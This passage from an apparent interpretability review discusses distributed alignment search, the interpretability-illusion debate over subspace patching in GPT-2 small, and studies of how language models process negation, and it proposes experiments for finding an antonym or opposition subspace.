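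But the 1.8 comes from using (0, 0.4, 0.2) without rescaling it. Patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1. With the rescaled vector, the activation becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but in this network rescaling removes it.

Even with the corrected calculation, the spurious direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes the test, because removing its disconnected part leaves the same vector. The test can't separate the two directions here because the genuine signal runs through the same layer. It works better in GPT-2, where the signal bypasses the MLP through the residual stream.

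This makes the boundaries between components important. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the small network's coordinates can swap the roles of the "illusory" direction and the genuine one. The MLP in GPT-2 might likewise contain two meaningful subspaces whose effects cancel out. In the worked example, patching along (1, 1)/√2 raises the second number by 1 and patching along (1, −1)/√2 lowers it by 1. One could describe these as two active signals or as no signal. Makelov and colleagues think exact cancellation is unlikely to be common, and the result with random weights supports them, because training cannot have created cancelling signals in a random MLP.

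Wu and colleagues also doubt that the effect in the MLP is large enough to matter, since the patch changed only 4.2 percent of the answers. They note that a 50 percent fall in the logit difference could mean that the probability of the right name fell only from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is a fair criticism of the measure, but GPT-2's logit difference in this task averages about 3.5, which makes the right name about 33 times as likely as the wrong one. A fall of 46.7 percent from that average would leave it only about 6.5 times as likely. Several components with effects of this size could together change the answer.

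In an experiment on facts in GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of prompts. For example, a patch might have to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by using the activation from a prompt about the Colosseum. Wu and colleagues also object that a direction can succeed simply by carrying over the source prompt's answer. Antonym experiments face the same risk, because a subspace can copy *cold* from one prompt to another without containing any information about opposites.

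Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment and got results consistent with the original. DAS reached an interchange accuracy of about 70 percent in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4 percent in the MLP. They interpreted the 4 percent as a failure to find any relevant structure. Both groups find the residual stream subspace convincing and disagree mainly about how to describe the MLP subspace.

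In the repeat, DAS found nothing in any single head of layer 8, but it reached 48 percent on the combined output of the layer's heads. On heads 6 and 10 as a pair, which earlier work had identified as important, it reached less than 20 percent. Searching one head at a time could also miss an antonym subspace.

### Splitting GPT-2 small into subspaces without a target

One way to avoid fitting a subspace to the output is to find the subspace before patching it. Huang and Hahn (2025) did this for the residual stream of GPT-2 small, without labels or prompt pairs, in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*.

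The method relies on the fact that many properties of a text exclude one another. For example, the current word can't be both *hot* and *cold*. Suppose the model stores the current word in one subspace and the topic in another. The activations for *hot* should then lie close together in the first subspace, whatever the topic is. A subspace that mixed half of each would scatter them, because each combination of word and topic would have its own position.

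Huang and Hahn learn a rotation of the residual stream and divide the rotated coordinates into blocks. They train the rotation to minimise the average distance between each activation and its nearest neighbour, measured within each block. When two blocks still share a lot of information, they merge them and continue training.

Huang and Hahn interpreted each subspace by finding other texts with similar activations in it and checking what those texts had in common. In one example from layer 4, four subspaces at the same token seemed to encode the current token, the previous token, the position and the topic. They report that most subspaces had a consistent interpretation, but that some varied in meaning and some small ones remained unclear.

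They also ran five causal tests based on GPT-2's known circuits for completing names and comparing years. In each test, they changed one piece of information in the prompt, such as the position of the repeated name, and patched the subspaces one at a time. If the model stores that information in a single subspace, patching that subspace should produce most of the effect. They measured how concentrated the effects were with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all subspaces have equal effects and close to 1 when one subspace accounts for nearly all of the effect.

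The average score over the five tests was 0.71. Groups of sparse autoencoder features scored 0.56, principal components 0.38 or 0.32 depending on their order, and random subspaces 0.21. Huang and Hahn regard scores above 0.6 as satisfactory. The repeated name was less concentrated, with a score of 0.50 before any correction for the subspaces' size or variance. The 0.71 is probably slightly too high, because it comes from the settings that did best on these same tests.

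The illusion is less of a concern with this method than with DAS, because the training objective does not reward combining a disconnected direction with a dormant one. But the method is too coarse to find an axis of opposition by itself. It starts from blocks of at least 32 dimensions, and Huang and Hahn expect the model to store properties with few possible values, such as sentiment, in much smaller subspaces. *Hot* and *cold* would probably share the subspace for the current word with the rest of the vocabulary.

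The decomposition could help more with finding the subspace that carries the instruction to give an opposite. One could patch each of its subspaces between "The opposite of hot is" and "A word similar to hot is". If patching one subspace produced most of the effect, that subspace would be a candidate, and it would not have been trained to produce antonyms.

### Learned and simpler directions in Qwen2.5-3B

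Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, compared DAS directly with simpler methods in a model about 25 times the size of GPT-2 small. They used texts in which an object has two colours, such as a cup that is really blue but looks green in a painting. Each text ended by mentioning the object again. They looked for a subspace that determines which of the two colours the model gives next, training it on about 160 to 240 examples at layer 34 of 36.

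With one dimension, DAS changed the answer to the painting's colour on 96% of the held-out examples, averaged over three runs. The difference between the average activations for the two contexts succeeded on 59%, and a random direction on 56%. In one of these runs, DAS succeeded on 88% with one dimension, 97% with two and 100% with four.

The random direction's score of 0.56 is surprisingly high, since random directions flipped almost no answers in the sentiment experiments. Steele and colleagues attribute it to leakage, meaning that their intervention transmits some colour information whatever the direction. Some prompts may also have favoured the painting's colour before the patch, which could be checked by measuring the score without a patch. The clearest result is therefore the 0.40 gap between the learned and random directions.

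The simple average did no better than chance here, but directions found without using the output had large effects for sentiment. So even if the average difference between "opposite" and "similar" prompts had no effect in GPT-2, a learned subspace might still have one.

Steele and colleagues also found that a single random control can be misleading. In a steering test, 20 random directions of equal length each changed between 16 and 58 percent of the answers, averaging 40 percent. The difference of averages changed 48 percent, so whether it seemed to work would depend on which random direction it was compared with.

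Their most demanding test applied a subspace to contexts it had not been trained on. For example, they trained an eight-dimensional subspace on sentences that begin "If things were different" and tested it on sentences about beliefs or the past. In these transfers, Qwen changed its answer 81 to 85 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 38 percent for random subspaces of the same size. But every context used the same four colours, so a subspace that encoded the colour the model was about to output might transfer just as well as one that encoded which context to use.

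A subspace can control one use of information but not another. In a separate experiment, the prompt included a rule that blue and green things go to Anna while red and brown things go to Ben. Patching a subspace trained on the colour question changed every reported colour but never changed who received the object. Patching one trained on the recipient changed every recipient and 32 percent of the reported colours. By analogy, a subspace that determines GPT-2's answer to "The opposite of hot is" might have no effect when the model completes "from hot to".

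Steele and colleagues used GPT-2 only to check their software. GPT-2 applied the rule no better than chance, so they report no results for it.

### A proposed antonym test for GPT-2 small

The following design is a proposal for applying these lessons to antonyms in GPT-2 small. It uses three kinds of prompt:

- "The opposite of hot is"
- "A word similar to hot is"
- "The opposite of tall is"

The relation (*opposite* or *similar*) and the test word (*hot* or *tall*) can each be changed while the other stays fixed. Each test word needs a single-token opposite and a single-token similar word, such as *cold* and *warm* for *hot*, or *short* and *high* for *tall*. The test should exclude pairs such as *happy* and *unhappy*, because the model could produce the second word by adding a prefix.

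The first step is to check that GPT-2 does the task. For *hot*, the score is the logit difference

D = logit(*cold*) − logit(*warm*)

and the model should prefer *cold* after the "opposite" prompt and *warm* after the "similar" one. GPT-2 small may fail this for many words. Adding a few examples of the relevant relation before each prompt could help, but if too few words pass even then, the test should stop there.

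The words are then split into three separate sets, one for training *U*, one for choosing the layer and the number of dimensions, and one for the final test. All the words on a scale, such as *hot*, *cold*, *warm* and *chilly*, should be in the same set. Otherwise DAS could learn about temperature in training and appear to generalise when tested on *chilly*. The final set should also contain some prompts with different wording.

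Prompt length needs a control too. "A word similar to hot is" is one token longer than "The opposite of hot is", so DAS might use positional information instead of the relation. "The exact opposite of hot is" avoids this problem because it is the same length as the "similar" prompt.

#### Separating the relation from the answer

The most important choice is the source prompt. Suppose the base prompt is "A word similar to hot is". If the source is "The opposite of hot is", patching a subspace can succeed just by copying the answer, *cold*. "The opposite of tall is" is a better source because copying the relation would still produce *cold*, while copying the answer would produce *short*.

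| What the subspace transmits | The model should answer as if the prompt were | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | A word similar to hot is | *warm* |
| The relation | The opposite of hot is | *cold* |
| The word | A word similar to tall is | *high* |
| The relation and the word, or the finished answer | The opposite of tall is | *short* |

*Cold* appears in neither prompt and is not the normal answer to either. If the patch makes the model produce it for held-out words, the subspace must carry something that the model combines with *hot*.

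DAS should therefore train on pairs of this kind, with the patch at the last token. The training set should also include pairs with the same relation. For example, patching from "The opposite of tall is" into "The opposite of hot is" should leave the answer at *cold*.

To compare layers, one can express the effect as a share of the normal difference between the two relations:

effect = (D_patched − D_similar) / (D_opposite − D_similar)

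If *D* is −1 for the "similar" prompt, 2 for the "opposite" prompt and 1.1 after the patch, the effect is 2.1/3, or 70 percent.

#### Ceiling and controls

The effect also needs an upper reference point, which comes from replacing the whole activation at the last token with the one from "The opposite of hot is". This prompt has to keep the same word, *hot*, because the whole activation from the *tall* prompt could also bring in information about *tall* or *short*.

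In the first layers, this full patch may do little because information about the instruction has not yet reached the last token. In the last layers, it should work almost perfectly, but mostly by copying *cold*. A relation subspace is most likely to be in the layers between these, where the full patch works and the patch from the *tall* prompt produces *cold* rather than *short*.

Random subspaces used as a control should have the same number of dimensions as the learned one and replace the same amount of the activation. Steele and colleagues' steering results suggest using at least 20 random subspaces. A stricter control is to train DAS in the same way on an MLP where the full patch has no effect. Any success on held-out words in that MLP would show how large an effect DAS can create through a dormant direction.

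The main search should be in the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend. They also advise checking how a patch achieves its effect, not only whether it does. For antonyms, this would mean identifying the later heads that respond to the patch, then checking that the effect survives when the part of the subspace those heads can't read is removed. The earlier heads that respond to the word *opposite* should also write to the subspace during normal processing.

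#### Ablation and ordinary text

To test whether the model needs the subspace, one would replace the activation's position in the subspace with its average over "opposite" and "similar" prompts. The two kinds of prompt should then produce more similar values of *D*, while answers about capital cities or past tenses should hardly change. If those answers also got worse, the subspace would carry a more general signal, such as that the prompt asks for a particular word.

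If the patch worked but the ablation did little, the subspace would be sufficient but not necessary, perhaps because other heads carry a copy of the instruction. If only the ablation had an effect, the subspace might support the computation without specifying the relation. Even if both worked, the illusion would remain a possible explanation unless the checks on earlier and later heads also succeeded.

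A test on ordinary text would show whether the subspace matters outside these artificial prompts. It could follow the method in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. They found a small subspace that represents the number of characters in the current line, set it to zero, and compared the effect on the loss with that of zeroing a random subspace of the same size. The loss rises when the model gives the actual next token a lower probability. Zeroing the character-count subspace had a large effect only when the next token was a line break.

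For antonyms, one group would be words that complete a pair of opposites, such as *cold* in "from hot to cold", and the other would be all other words. If the loss rose only in the first group, that would suggest that GPT-2 uses the subspace for opposites in general. If it rose in both, that would mean that the subspace has other functions. If it changed in neither, GPT-2 might use the subspace only for explicit requests for an opposite, which are so rare in ordinary text that an effect on them could be too small to see in the average loss.

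#### Testing for an axis of opposition

Even complete success with the relation subspace would show only that GPT-2 has an internal instruction to give an opposite, much like a function vector, which acts on whatever word the prompt contains. It would not reveal an axis of opposition.

A search for an axis has to change the adjective. For example, one could patch from "The opposite of tall is" into "The opposite of hot is" at the adjective's position, with *short* as the desired answer. Patching the full activation again gives the upper limit, but in the first layer this amounts to replacing the word in the prompt. The number of dimensions a learned subspace needs to work on held-out words is more informative. If it needs dozens, it probably encodes which word is present rather than the word's position on a scale.

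A more specific test would use "The opposite of cold is" as the source. Only the position on the temperature scale would then change, and the answer should become *hot*. Suppose DAS learned one direction from antonym pairs for temperature, height and speed. If patching along that direction also reversed the answers for *rich* and *poor*, GPT-2 would have a polarity direction shared across scales. If patching worked only on the scales used in training, and a separate direction worked for wealth, the model would more likely have a different axis for each scale.

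## Evidence from negated sentences

Replacing *hot* with *cold* and inserting *not* both reverse "The soup is hot", but the results differ in meaning. Cold soup isn't hot, but soup that isn't hot may be lukewarm, so "not hot" doesn't entail "cold". The inference does hold for complementary opposites, since a whole number that isn't odd must be even. With converse opposites, such as *teacher* and *pupil*, negating one word gives little reason to infer the other, since most people who aren't Ben's teacher aren't his pupil either. *Not* also applies to words without an obvious opposite, such as *purple* or *Madrid*.

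Researchers who model meaning with word vectors have disagreed about how close negation is to antonymy. *Towards logical negation for compositional distributional semantics* (2020) describes several proposals. One projects onto the subspace orthogonal to the word's vector, so that "not red" has nothing in common with *red*. Another inverts only part of the vector, on the grounds that "not red" is still a colour. A third trains a network to output the antonym. *Revisiting Additive Compositionality* (2021) derives its NOT operation for vectors that describe a word relative to a fixed category, such as emotions. Within the category, an antonym's vector is a negative multiple of the original word's. That derivation concerns older methods with one vector per word, so whether GPT-2 does anything similar with *not* has to be tested.

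### What a shared direction would require

Suppose *hot* is at 2 on a temperature axis and *cold* is at −2. If *not* works like replacing a word with its antonym, it must move *hot* down and *cold* up, so it can't work by adding the same vector to every word.

So a "negation direction" that is the same in every sentence can't be an axis of opposition. It could be an instruction, like the antonym function vector, that later layers apply to a particular word.

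How far the word moves also matters. "Not hot" could end up at −2, where *cold* is, or only at 0. In people, negation "mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives", according to the title of a 2024 paper by Zuanazzi and colleagues.

### Negation on the good–bad axis

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) ran the closest existing test in GPT-2 small in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of their sentiment paper. They wrote 27 examples of negation, such as "You never fail" and "Don't doubt it", and compared the negated word's position along the good–bad direction in layers 1 and 10. *Fail* and *doubt* were on the negative side in layer 1 and on the positive side in layer 10. The negated word changed sides in 78 to 100 percent of the examples, depending on how they had found the direction.

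The median size of the change ranged from 44 to 107 percent across the five directions. If this percentage is the word's distance beyond the midpoint relative to its starting distance, then in three of the five directions the typical negated word ends up at most about two-thirds as far from the midpoint as it started, on the opposite side. "Not bad" would then be on the good side, but closer to the midpoint than *bad* is.

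This is consistent with movement along an axis of opposition, but the evidence is weak. Tigges and colleagues report no comparison with the same words in sentences without negation, and a word's position on the axis might change between layers 1 and 10 even without negation. By layer 10 of 12, the vector at *doubt* also carries information about the next word, which negation changes too. They also didn't patch the flipped position into another sentence, so it is unknown whether GPT-2 uses it.

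### The Negation Effect Score in GPT-2 small

Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, studied negation in GPT-2 small causally. They built 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences from eight templates and seven forms of negation, including *not*, *never* and *can't*. Their Negation Effect Score (NES) compares the probability of one target token *t* after the affirmative beginning *a* and after the negated beginning *n*:

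NES = log P(t | a) − log P(t | n)

If *Paris* has a probability of 0.08 after "The capital of France is" and 0.01 after "The capital of France is not", the score is log 8, or about 2.1. The table gives the results for GPT-2 without any intervention.

| Template | Mean NES | Share of pairs above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 2.04 | 100.0% |
| Likes | 3.76 | 100.0% |
| Job | 1.30 | 83.7% |
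| Colour | 0.99 | 86.3% |
| Ability (*can*) | 0.96 | 60.3% |
| Object in a container | 1.88 | 55.0% |
| Has an object | 0.08 | 50.8% |
| Drives a vehicle | −2.26 | 24.6% |

Al Mofael and colleagues count every score above zero as a failure, which makes sense if the target is a wrong answer such as *London*, which should become more likely after *not*. But they explain the failures by a factual bias that overrides the negation, which suggests that the targets are true completions such as *Paris*. A model that handled negation correctly would then score above zero, and the 100 percent failure rate for capitals would mean that the model was right every time.

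Neither sign would show that the model understands negation, though. After "The capital of France is not", GPT-2 has to assign some probability to continuations such as *a*, *the* and *only*, so *Paris* would lose probability even if the meaning of *not* had no effect on the prediction. "The capital of France is also" would probably lower it as well. NES only measures how sensitive one token's probability is to the inserted word. A stronger conclusion would require a second candidate answer and a control that inserts a word like *also*.

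### What patching and ablation changed

For the interventions, Al Mofael and colleagues used 1,340 pairs about abilities, such as "can jump" and "cannot jump", divided equally among five forms of negation. They used 938 pairs to choose attention heads and the other 402 to test them. At the last token before the target, they replaced a layer's attention output in the negated sentence with its output in the affirmative one, and then did the same for single heads. The effects were largest in layers 4 to 6, especially for head 11 in layer 5 and head 4 in layer 4.

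Patching these two heads raised NES. The formula implies a drift away from the affirmative sentence, though the researchers read the rise as a drift towards it. P(t | a) doesn't change, so NES can rise only if the target becomes less likely after the negated beginning. A patch that carried over everything from the affirmative sentence would make the two probabilities equal and bring NES to zero. Ability sentences averaged an NES of 0.96 before patching. If the balanced sample had a similar average, the patch moved the model further from its affirmative prediction.

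Setting the top heads' outputs to zero also raised NES for all five forms of negation, while ablating random heads had little effect. In a "rescue" step, the researchers then replaced the zeros with the affirmative outputs, and NES rose further. This replacement gives the same result as patching the heads directly, so it isn't an independent test of sufficiency.

Both interventions made the target less likely after a negated beginning. The simplest explanation is that these heads normally make it more likely there. They may handle negation, or they may help predict any verb that could follow *cannot*. Given the results for random heads, removing just any heads probably wouldn't have the same effect, but tying these heads to *not* would require a comparison with *also* or *often* in place of the negation. The paper shows the size of these effects only in plots.

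The effect almost vanished when Al Mofael and colleagues applied the same interventions to xNot360, an outside dataset of 360 sentence pairs. Ablating eight heads lowered the mean NES from 0.762 to 0.755, the opposite direction from the main experiment, and changed the ratio between the two probabilities by less than 1 percent. The rescue step raised the mean NES to 0.764. They call the effect small but consistent and suggest that the heads work differently in natural text.

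The data set doesn't support that explanation very well. Al Mofael and colleagues describe xNot360 as naturally occurring pairs of affirmative and negated sentences, but its creators, Nguyen, Goebel and colleagues (2023), report in *A negation detection assessment of GPTs* that they built it from templates and that only 180 of the 360 pairs negate each other. The other 180 include pairs that only look like negations. In one of them, the first sentence predicts a pass in the bar exam after hard study and the second predicts a fail without it, so both can be true. An average over all the pairs therefore mixes real negations with sentences that merely contain *not*. When Nguyen and colleagues asked GPT-2 whether one sentence negated the other, it was right on 50 percent of the pairs because it answered yes every time.

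### Reacting to "not" without getting the answer right

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, measured accuracy and sensitivity separately in six larger models. For "An animal that cannot fly is a", the right answer might be a mammal and the wrong one *bird*. They count a model as accurate if the right answer has a higher logit than the wrong one, and as sensitive if the negation shifts the logit difference toward the right answer, even if the wrong answer stays ahead.

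On 648 pairs of prompts, sensitivity was between 95 and 98 percent in all six models, but accuracy on the negated prompts was only 45 to 58 percent. So a model can respond to *not* almost every time and still choose the wrong answer about half the time. NES can't detect this gap because it doesn't compare the answer with a rival. It is even less demanding than Zhou and colleagues' sensitivity because a general fall in the probability of all nouns would affect NES but not their measure.

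In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, attention outputs at the last token promoted *solid* after "not gas" and *inland* after a phrase meaning "not located near the ocean". This resembles a word-to-opposite map, but "not in Asia" promoted *America*, which is an alternative to Asia rather than its antonym.

A language model judged the ten tokens that each layer promoted most. It found one related to "not Y" in at least one layer for over 80 percent of prompts, and found tokens related to Y among the most suppressed ones for over 30 percent. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models mainly construct a new meaning and suppress the old one to a lesser extent. The comparison is biased towards construction, since far more words count as "not gas", for example, than as "gas", and nine layers of ten tokens give 90 chances to find one.

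### A shared negation signal in larger models

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" The 105,048 pairs come from six benchmarks. When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated question in 37 to 71 percent of cases across the models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52 percent and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 40 percent.

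Yoon and colleagues examined activations in four open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, using only questions on which the model had switched to a suitable alternative. For each pair of original and negated questions, they subtracted the original question's last-token activation from the negated question's. In Gemma 3 12B, these differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.853 with their mean, even though the answers varied. They call this mean the negation signal.

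Subtracting this signal from the negated question in layer 24 of Gemma raised the share of original answers from 4.6 to 41.8 percent. In Qwen3.5 9B, the share rose only from 1.1 to 11.6 percent, and in Llama 3.1 8B it barely changed (from 19.6 to 19.7 percent), though steering had more effect in Llama's earlier layers. The comparison is with no steering, so another vector of the same length might also have disturbed Gemma's answers, though a random one would be unlikely to bring back *Madrid* in particular.

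Like a function vector, the signal is nearly the same for all questions, so later layers have to compute the new answer. Some heads attend less to *Spain*, which weakens the retrieval of *Madrid*, and others attend more to the words that specify the kind of answer. MLP neurons then promote candidates such as *Paris*. Restoring five heads and 256 neurons to their values from the original question moved Gemma's preference 35.2 percent of the way back to the original answer, compared with 2.2 percent for random sets of components.

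### The two learned subspaces

Yoon and colleagues then used DAS, which searches for subspaces by gradient descent, to separate the category of an answer from the choice of answer within that category. They trained an **answer-category space** on pairs of questions from different categories, such as a city and a sport, so that patching it would make answers from the source question's category more likely without favouring the source question's own answer. They also trained a **candidate-preference space** for each category. For cities, patching this space from "What is the capital of France?" into "What is the capital of Spain?" had to change the answer from *Madrid* to *Paris*.

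Each space has four dimensions, and none of the training questions contained a negation. The table gives the results on 720 held-out pairs of ordinary questions about cities, people, religions and sports. A shift of 100 percent means the model favours the source's answer, or category, as strongly on the patched question as on the source question.

| Model | Candidate space: shift towards the other answer | Category space: shift towards the other category | Category space: shift between answers within a category |
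|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 30–39% | 80% | 4.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32–38% | 74% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9–14% | 142% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 12–45% | 104% | 1.0% |

Random four-dimensional spaces produced shifts between −1.7 and 0.4 percent. The last column is a better check, since it shows that the category space hardly affects which answer the model prefers within a category. The category figures are imprecise, with an interval from 58 to 280 percent for Llama. In three of the four models, patching the category space also had a larger effect than patching the whole activation, which makes it worth checking whether the model's own heads write to and read from the space.

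The candidate space was trained to carry over a finished answer. In Gemma 3 12B, which has 48 layers, it ran from layer 38 to layer 42 or 44, depending on the category. An answer may already be close to its final form in those layers. The space shows which answer the model is about to give, but not how negation changed that answer.

Yoon and colleagues kept both spaces fixed and compared original and negated questions. Negation moved positions in the candidate space but left those in the category space largely unchanged. The researchers caution that similar positions don't prove that the category information still affects the answer in negated questions.

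Within a category, the movement in the candidate space had a similar direction whatever the original answer was. It led towards the answer the model gave most often under negation, such as a particular city. This explains some of the failures, because the most frequent answer is sometimes the one the model should avoid. It also differs greatly from antonymy, since a model that responded to "not hot", "not big" and "not late" by moving towards the same adjective would almost never produce an opposite.

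None of these findings has been tested at GPT-2's scale. The smallest model in the study is about 32 times the size of GPT-2 small. The study's only overlap with Al Mofael and colleagues' work is that both suggest middle-layer attention heads matter for negated sentences.

### Why neither study answers the antonym question

The two designs complement each other. Al Mofael and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, but they scored a single token and removed whole heads, so their results don't identify a subspace. Yoon and colleagues scored the original answer against an alternative and learned subspaces, but they used much larger models and learned the subspaces only from questions without negation. Their mechanism also describes cases the model handled well, whereas the GPT-2 experiments included sentences regardless of how well the model handled them.

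Neither study tests antonym pairs. Capitals, people and sports have no opposites, and the GPT-2 templates never replace *hot* with *cold*. *oLMpics* (2019) combined negation with antonymy by asking models to fill the gap in "He was [blank] fast, he was very slow" with *not* or *very*. A GloVe baseline did about as well as the language models, so the task may require little more than knowing how the two words are related. GPT-2 can't use *slow* to fill the gap because the word comes later, but one could compare the probability of *slow* after "He was not fast, he was very" and after "He was very fast, he was very".

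Negation vectors could also be compared directly with antonym vectors. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) built function vectors for negation tasks in GPT-J, the model in which Todd and colleagues found an antonym vector. However, the tasks include finding the negation word in a sentence, so the vectors may cause the model to look for *not* rather than reverse a meaning. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) takes a more suitable approach, computing a direction from sentences that differ only in polarity, such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". It then adds the direction to insert negation or subtracts it to remove negation.

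### An experiment that could show a shared subspace

A test in GPT-2 small could use four sentences for each pair of opposites: "The soup is hot.", "The soup is not hot.", "The soup is cold." and "The soup is not cold." The full stop is the best place to compare them because it is the same token in all four and may hold a summary of the sentence, as punctuation does for sentiment. The test should first check whether GPT-2 favours *cold* over *hot* more after "The soup is not hot. It is" than after "The soup is hot. It is".

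One would then find a temperature axis *u* from other affirmative sentences and measure how far *not* moves the activation *h* along it:

r_hot = (u·h_not hot − u·h_hot) / (u·h_cold − u·h_hot)

The value r_hot is 0 if *not* has no effect along the axis, 0.5 if "not hot" falls halfway between *hot* and *cold*, and 1 if it coincides with *cold*. r_cold is defined the same way, with the two words swapped. Both values are essential because *not* could shift both words in the same direction. Suppose *hot* is at 2, *cold* is at −2 and *not* always subtracts 1. Then r_hot is 0.25 and r_cold is −0.25, so their average is 0. If *not* instead moves both words to 0, each value is 0.5. The average is clearly positive only if *not* moves each word towards its opposite.

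In the causal part, researchers would learn one subspace from antonym replacements and another from negations, then test each on the other kind of change. For example, they could patch the antonym subspace from "The soup is not hot." into "The soup is hot." at the full stop and check whether the next sentence shifts towards *cold*. Patching from "The soup is not cold." into "The soup is cold." should shift it towards *hot*. To support a claim about all opposites, the test words should again come from scales that weren't used in training.

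Suitable controls are a subspace for height that changes the activation by the same amount, and source sentences with "still hot" or "very hot". If the subspaces transferred in both directions and the controls did not, negation and antonymy would share a subspace that GPT-2 uses. If each subspace worked only on its own kind of change, GPT-2 would have to represent "not hot" and *cold* differently, even if it predicted similar words after both.

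Another check is to compare opposites that have a middle ground with opposites that don't. A model that represents what the sentences mean should place "not dead" almost where it places *alive*, but "not hot" between *hot* and *cold*. If *r* were the same for both pairs, the model would more likely be applying a fixed operation for *not* that ignores whether there is a middle ground.
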